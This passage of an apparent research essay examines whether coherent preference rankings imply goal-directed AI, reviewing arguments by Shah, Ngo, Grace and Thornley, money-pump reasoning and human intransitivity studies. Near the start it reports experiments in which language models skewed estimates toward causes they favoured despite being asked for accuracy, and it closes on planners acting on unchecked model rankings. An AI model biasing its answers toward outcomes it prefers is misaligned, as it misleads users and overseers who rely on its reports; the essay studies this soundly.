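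This fits the definition of goal pursuit better than the advice about donations does, because the models' answers changed when the researchers changed what those answers would cause. The models may only have guessed that the user wanted the good cause to win, as the Qwen model's reasoning partly suggests. Even so, they chose numbers based on their effects, despite an explicit request for accuracy.

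Betley and colleagues also tested stated preferences. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, and in separate conversations asked them to pick between two activities at random for a user who couldn't decide. Several models' "random" picks leaned towards the activities they had said they preferred. These models may only have been repeating their ranking when the user had asked for something else. But in a small exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of effect and didn't find it. It may be easier to see in how long a model keeps trying than in how well it writes.

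These biases were often small and varied a lot between companies. OpenAI's models showed less bias than Anthropic's in the giraffe bet, perhaps because they have weaker moral preferences or because they are better at keeping those preferences out of their estimates. The researchers don't claim that the models pursue the same values everywhere.

A model only has to favour one cause over another to bias an estimate towards the good cause, so the bias does not depend on a coherent ranking of hundreds of outcomes either.

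## What the counterexamples refute and what they leave standing

Someone who argues from coherent preferences to goals could mean that coherence guarantees a goal, or only that it makes one more likely. Another claim is that incoherent systems lose things they value, so pressure to avoid such losses should make them more coherent and better at pursuing goals over time. The rankers show that coherence does not guarantee a goal, and they limit how much it can count as evidence of one, but they have almost no bearing on the claim about pressure.

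### Whether coherence guarantees a goal

Ana's program is enough to refute the claim that coherence guarantees a goal, since its ranking is coherent and it has none.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a different objection to the same inference, now the best known, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For a robot that only twitches, we can list what it would do next after every possible history of the world, and define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the robot does what is on the list and 0 otherwise. The robot scores the maximum at every step, so it is a perfect utility maximiser, although it doesn't seem to have a goal. The same construction works for a system that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", or one that follows a table of random actions.

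This utility function is trivial. We have to know what the robot does before we can write the function down, so it can't help us predict anything, and any behaviour would fit it. Ana's program still has no goal, but its ranking has real content. It ranks outcomes, such as a park or a library, instead of its own movements, and a single cycle would have shown the ranking to be incoherent. Someone who has seen the program put the park above the library and the library above the car park can predict that it will put the park above the car park.

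The difference matters because a natural answer to Shah is to allow only utility functions over outcomes. That restriction excludes the function he wrote for the twitching robot, but not the one for Ana's program.

### States, histories and final outcomes

It is hard to say what counts as an outcome when we judge behaviour in the real world. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Her preferences are circular if they are about which city to be in, but they may be consistent if they are about whole journeys, because she may like round trips.

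Ngo gives two reasons not to require that preferences be about the state of the world at a single moment. First, this would exclude ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not contain enough information to tell whether that has happened, because records can disappear or be false. Second, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since she is older and remembers the trip. Unless we ignore some of these differences, she never faces the same choice twice, and nothing she does can prove her incoherent. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour. He later said he was no longer sure his definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

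Rankers avoid this difficulty because somebody fixes the options in advance. The clinic's record is the same in every comparison, and a language model reads the same description of the kayak each time. So when the verdicts are transitive, that is a fact about the verdicts and not a product of how we chose to describe the options.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes the coherence of behaviour non-trivial by giving value only to the state in which a system ends up. Suppose a lift can reach any floor in a minute, and only its position at midnight counts. If the lift always stays where it starts, it can't be maximising any real preference about floors. Staying on the second floor when it could go to the fifth implies that the second is at least as good, and staying on the fifth when it could go to the second implies the reverse. The same reasoning applies to every pair of floors, so all the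 floors must be equally good. The theorem states that a policy fits some real preference about final states unless its choices force all of those states to be equally good in this way.

Coherence in this stricter sense doesn't guarantee a goal either. Suppose the lift returns to the ground floor whenever it is empty. It passes the test because it always ends up there, as if it valued being on the ground floor. But if an electrician wired the motor backwards, the controller would keep sending the command "down" while the lift rose to the top.

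One commenter objected that the theorem assumes values over outcomes and doesn't explain why we should expect advanced AI to have them. The reply was that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximised something far away in time or space. That seems right, but then our reason to expect a goal comes from the planning rather than the theorem.

### Coherence as evidence

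Coherence could still be evidence of a goal. Suppose a researcher is about to test an unfamiliar system for coherence. She thinks it might answer at random, rank outcomes without pursuing any of them, or pursue a goal. The numbers in the table are only illustrative.

| Possibility | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Product | Probability after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
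| Answers at random | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Ranks without a goal | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.79 |
| Pursues a goal | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.20 |

We get the last column by dividing each product by their total, 0.455. The probability of a goal doubles from 0.10 to about 0.20, so coherence is evidence, in the ordinary sense, of a goal. But the probability rises only because coherence rules out random answers. The probability of a goalless ranker also doubles, so the odds of a goal pursuer against a goalless ranker stay at one to four.

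Asking more questions of the same kind could never raise the probability of a goal above 0.20, even though a random answerer's chance of passing would fall to almost zero.

A result changes the odds only if the goal pursuer and the goalless ranker have different chances of producing it. Suppose the researcher swaps the effects of the answers, as the clerk did with the work orders. She expects a goal pursuer to switch its answers 80% of the time, and either of the other systems to do so 5% of the time, perhaps by misreading the question. A switch is then 16 times as likely from a goal pursuer, so seeing one would change the odds of a goal from one to four to four to one, a probability of 0.80. If the system didn't switch, the probability would fall to about 0.05.

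Someone who starts out thinking a language model is as likely to have a goal as to be a goalless ranker will still think so after any number of coherent answers. Any reason to think a goal more likely would have to come from elsewhere, such as how developers trained the model or what it does when its answers have effects.

### Agents that fail the test

The example assumes that goal pursuers pass a coherence test as often as goalless rankers do. People are the goal pursuers we know best, and they don't always pass.

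In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky had students choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, which ran in even steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Some students tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the two ends, where the difference in chances was obvious. Their preferences formed a cycle, although they were presumably trying to win money throughout.

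Later researchers doubted that most of the cycles were real. Tversky had selected eight students out of 18 because their earlier answers looked intransitive. People also don't always give the same answer when asked the same question many times, so some cycles will appear by chance. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a better statistical test and found that only one of the eight clearly violated transitivity.

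Researchers have had similar arguments about newer data. In *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised a study by Kalenscher and colleagues of brain activity in people with supposedly intransitive preferences. They argued that the study's index of intransitivity had no basis in a quantitative model of choice, and they reclassified the participants using two standard criteria. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that someone who picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also picks x over z at least half the time. The random preference model lets people switch between rankings from one choice to the next, as long as each ranking is transitive. This model is much like the "parliament of thoughts" in language models.

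These criteria can conflict. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, but a mixture of transitive rankings can produce it. Now suppose someone picks A over B and B over C, each 90% of the time, but A over C only 50% of the time. This satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of transitive rankings can produce it, because at least 80% of the rankings would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C.

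Some cycles in human preferences do seem to be real. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna on a paradox in which each option is more likely than not to beat the next, all the way round a cycle. Suppose, for example, that three dice each have three equally likely results. Die A pays £2, £4 or £9, die B pays £1, £6 or £8, and die C pays £3, £5 or £7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine. Anyone who aims to pick the die that is more likely to win will have cyclic preferences because of that aim. Butler and Pogrebna concluded that the cycles in their experiments reflected intransitive preferences and not noise.

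Most comparisons that people make are transitive, though. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites an analysis of human and animal data that found relatively few violations. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 participants compared their motives in pairs, and 8% of triples were intransitive, compared with 2.6% when they compared ages, heights and weights. Participants could also call two motives equal, so each triple had 27 possible patterns of answers. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, a study of 94 students, explains that 14 of these patterns are intransitive, so random answers would violate transitivity about half the time. Even so, about a third of the 252 participants and about 40% of the students had at least one violation.

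If goal pursuers passed a strict test only 68% of the time, a pass in the researcher's example would raise the probability of a goal to 0.16 instead of 0.20. If she had already ruled out random answers, a pass would lower the probability from 0.20 to 0.16, because goalless rankers would pass more often than goal pursuers.

### The money pump

The claim about pressure starts from the losses that incoherent preferences can cause. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose she has an apple and pays a dealer a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. She now has an apple again and three fewer pennies, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Because money buys fruit and she would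 rather have any fruit than none, she has given up something she values and gained nothing.

This is called a money pump. Ngo's traveller would lose $150 just by paying fares, without meeting a dealer, if all she cared about was which city she was in. So the common objection that nobody will really try to exploit us like this doesn't rule out such losses.

Even so, a system that can lose money this way won't necessarily change. AI Impacts lists conditions under which it would: it can detect the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to matter to it, it treats them as a reason to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. It isn't obvious that it would treat the losses as a reason to change. The woman with the apple, for example, liked all three swaps, so she could conclude that they were worth three pennies.

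A comparator meets none of these conditions. Like a reward model on its own, it owns nothing, so it can't lose anything even if its outputs are as cyclic as the woman's preferences. The money pump argument applies to systems that already value something, so a coherent ranker without a goal is not a counterexample to it.

### Grace's argument for a force towards goals

Katja Grace used this pressure to answer Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but it could still make some behaviour more likely, and she thinks this is what we need to know to predict what advanced AI will do.

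She also argues that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent. Imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a chat, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, a robot might twitch because its preferences conflict. Some utility function fits its twitching perfectly, but the robot would start to behave differently if it could notice and resolve the conflict.

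In a more realistic example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays an extra $1 a week for morning classes they can't attend. Some odd preference would fit these choices, such as liking to agree to things. But if the program is trying to save money and get a good membership, it has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

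Grace describes three ways pressure toward coherence could act. A system could reform itself, its makers or a selection process could make it more coherent, or it could lose out to more coherent competitors. Selection during training is probably the easiest to picture. If developers reward a program for reaching a destination quickly, it will score badly when it drives in circles, and training will tend to remove the habit.

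She expects such reforms to also make systems more goal-directed. A system that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as 12, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated goal such as riding a dolphin. Its goals will stay much the same, but it will waste less in pursuing them, just as a company would waste less effort if it stopped switching between three chief executives with different plans.

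Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. It hasn't made people fully coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she notes that machines have sometimes done quickly what took evolution a very long time.

### Replies from Ngo and Shah

In a comment on the post, Ngo told Grace that he mainly wanted an explanation of what it means for a real system to have the internal preferences she describes, rather than a better argument about probability. He compared expected utility to health points in a video game. A character with no points left dies, and we could prove theorems about the game in which more points are always better. Real health is related to health points, but nobody knows exactly how.

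Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that health points would be a great advance if they worked for real patients, for example in deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that they could help there, much as utilities help economists. But he thought they would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to understand cells and metabolic pathways. He expected reasoning about an AI system's utilities to mislead its designers in a similar way.

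This is a fair criticism of much of the work on language models, where fitted utilities can predict answers well without explaining how the model produces them. The experiments that steered Gemma's choices between tasks begin to provide that explanation, but the same method didn't work on Qwen.

Shah's disagreement with Grace turned out to be small. He accepts her argument for a system that already cares about something reasonably simple. He had objected to an earlier step, which infers that a system cares about something because it is intelligent. Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals, which means having some drive towards something at least sometimes, and strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence pressure could turn weak goals into strong ones. They agreed that this pressure probably has no effect on a system with no goals,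 and that nobody knows how strong it is in other systems.

Sorting functions and simple search rankers have no goals, so the pressure has nothing to strengthen. Language models may be different, since some biased their estimates towards a good cause. If this bias is a weak goal, Grace's argument is a reason to watch whether it grows stronger.

### Thornley's argument about completeness

Other writers had made a stronger claim about money pumps, citing "coherence theorems" according to which any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to end up worse off by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when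 its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity. It has nothing to do with losses. The complete class theorem deals with strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Money pumps could fill the gap if violating any of the four conditions led to losses. Thornley argues that money pumps for completeness fail. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. She has the egg and the dollar. A dealer offers her the album for both, and she may accept, because she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept again, which leaves her a dollar worse off.

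But her preferences don't force her to make both trades. She can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album. Thornley argues that this rule protects her from every pump of this kind and never makes her act against her preferences. He assumes that she knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead, and has transitive strict preferences.

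Shah replied that Thornley was using an oddly narrow definition of a coherence theorem, and proved a simple one himself. His theorem assumes that an agent can always state how much it would pay to switch from one possible world to another, and that no round trip loses it money. If the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand payment to return to world 1. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible money pumps.

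Thornley and Shah hardly disagree about the mathematics, and Thornley's rule seems a good answer to the pump with the egg. But the rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, which a language model that starts afresh in each conversation can't do.

If Thornley is right, the threat of losses pushes agents to get rid of cycles in their preferences but not to rank every pair of options. An agent that nobody can exploit might leave many pairs unranked, while a sorting function ranks them all, so completeness would be a poor sign of agency. Completeness is also the part of coherence that forced choices can impose on a language model by leaving out answers such as "Depends".

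### Narrow rankers and general models

There is good reason to think a language model is more likely to have a goal than a sorting function's comparator is. The comparator does only one thing, while a language model can write, plan and use tools, so it has the means to pursue the outcomes it ranks highly. But this reason depends on the model's abilities, and it would apply just as well if the model's preferences were cyclic. Abilities don't guarantee a goal either. Shah describes a possible system that knows how to bring about different outcomes but never acts on this knowledge, although he agrees that nobody would build one.

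Coherence across many subjects might also be harder to achieve without a goal. One formula can rank web pages consistently, but consistent answers about animals, policies and sums of money may need something that ties them together. Suppose a goalless system had only a 30% chance of passing a broad test, instead of the 90% in the researcher's example. A pass would then raise the odds of a goal from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 0.43.

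This is probably the best case for treating coherence as evidence of goals, but it depends on the 30% figure, which nobody has measured. A language model could also answer consistently on many topics because it has learned a ranking that most writers share, which would make a system without goals much more likely to pass.

### Coherence that nobody built in

Another objection is that a comparator passes only because someone built it to compare numbers. Nobody designed language models to give consistent answers across thousands of separate conversations, so their coherence seems more significant.

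Transitivity is more significant when nothing guarantees it, because it then needs an explanation, but that explanation need not involve a goal. Majority voting doesn't guarantee transitivity, yet majority preferences in national elections rarely cycle, and the electorate doesn't acquire a goal of its own as a result.

Minerals can be ranked by which scratches which, and the ranking is transitive even though nobody arranged for it to be. Diamond scratches quartz, quartz scratches calcite, and diamond scratches calcite. A defender could reply to the voting example that the individual voters have goals, so somebody behind the coherence still wants something, but that reply doesn't apply to minerals.

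### Goalless rankings in systems that act

A ranking without goals can still become part of a system that has them, as happens when a programmer connects a chess scorer to search. Someone could connect a language model's ranking to a planner in the same way, by asking the model which of several predicted futures is best and then carrying out the plan that leads to it. Shah's objection does not apply to such a system, because his utility function for the twitching robot is one that an observer makes up to fit the robot's behaviour. He expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time.

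Researchers therefore have good reason to study what language models rank highly, even if the models don't act on their rankings now. For this purpose, the order of the outcomes matters more than whether it is coherent. A transitive ranking would be dangerous if it put a terrible outcome at the top, while a ranking with a few cycles among trivial outcomes might be harmless. Coherence would still make a planner that used the ranking more effective. If the ranking had a cycle among important outcomes, the planner's choice could depend on which pair it compared first, and it might later undo what it had done.

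The prompt the planner used would also matter. Gemma's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks reversed when a prompt gave it an evil persona, and GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives shrank when a critic reworded the options. A developer who tested the ranking with one prompt and ran the planner with another could build a system that pursued outcomes nobody had checked.
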